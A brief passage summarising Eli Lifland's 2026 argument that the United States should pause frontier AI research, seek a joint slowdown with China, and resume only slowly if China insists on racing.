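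Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that Washington was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume research only if China refused and seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.
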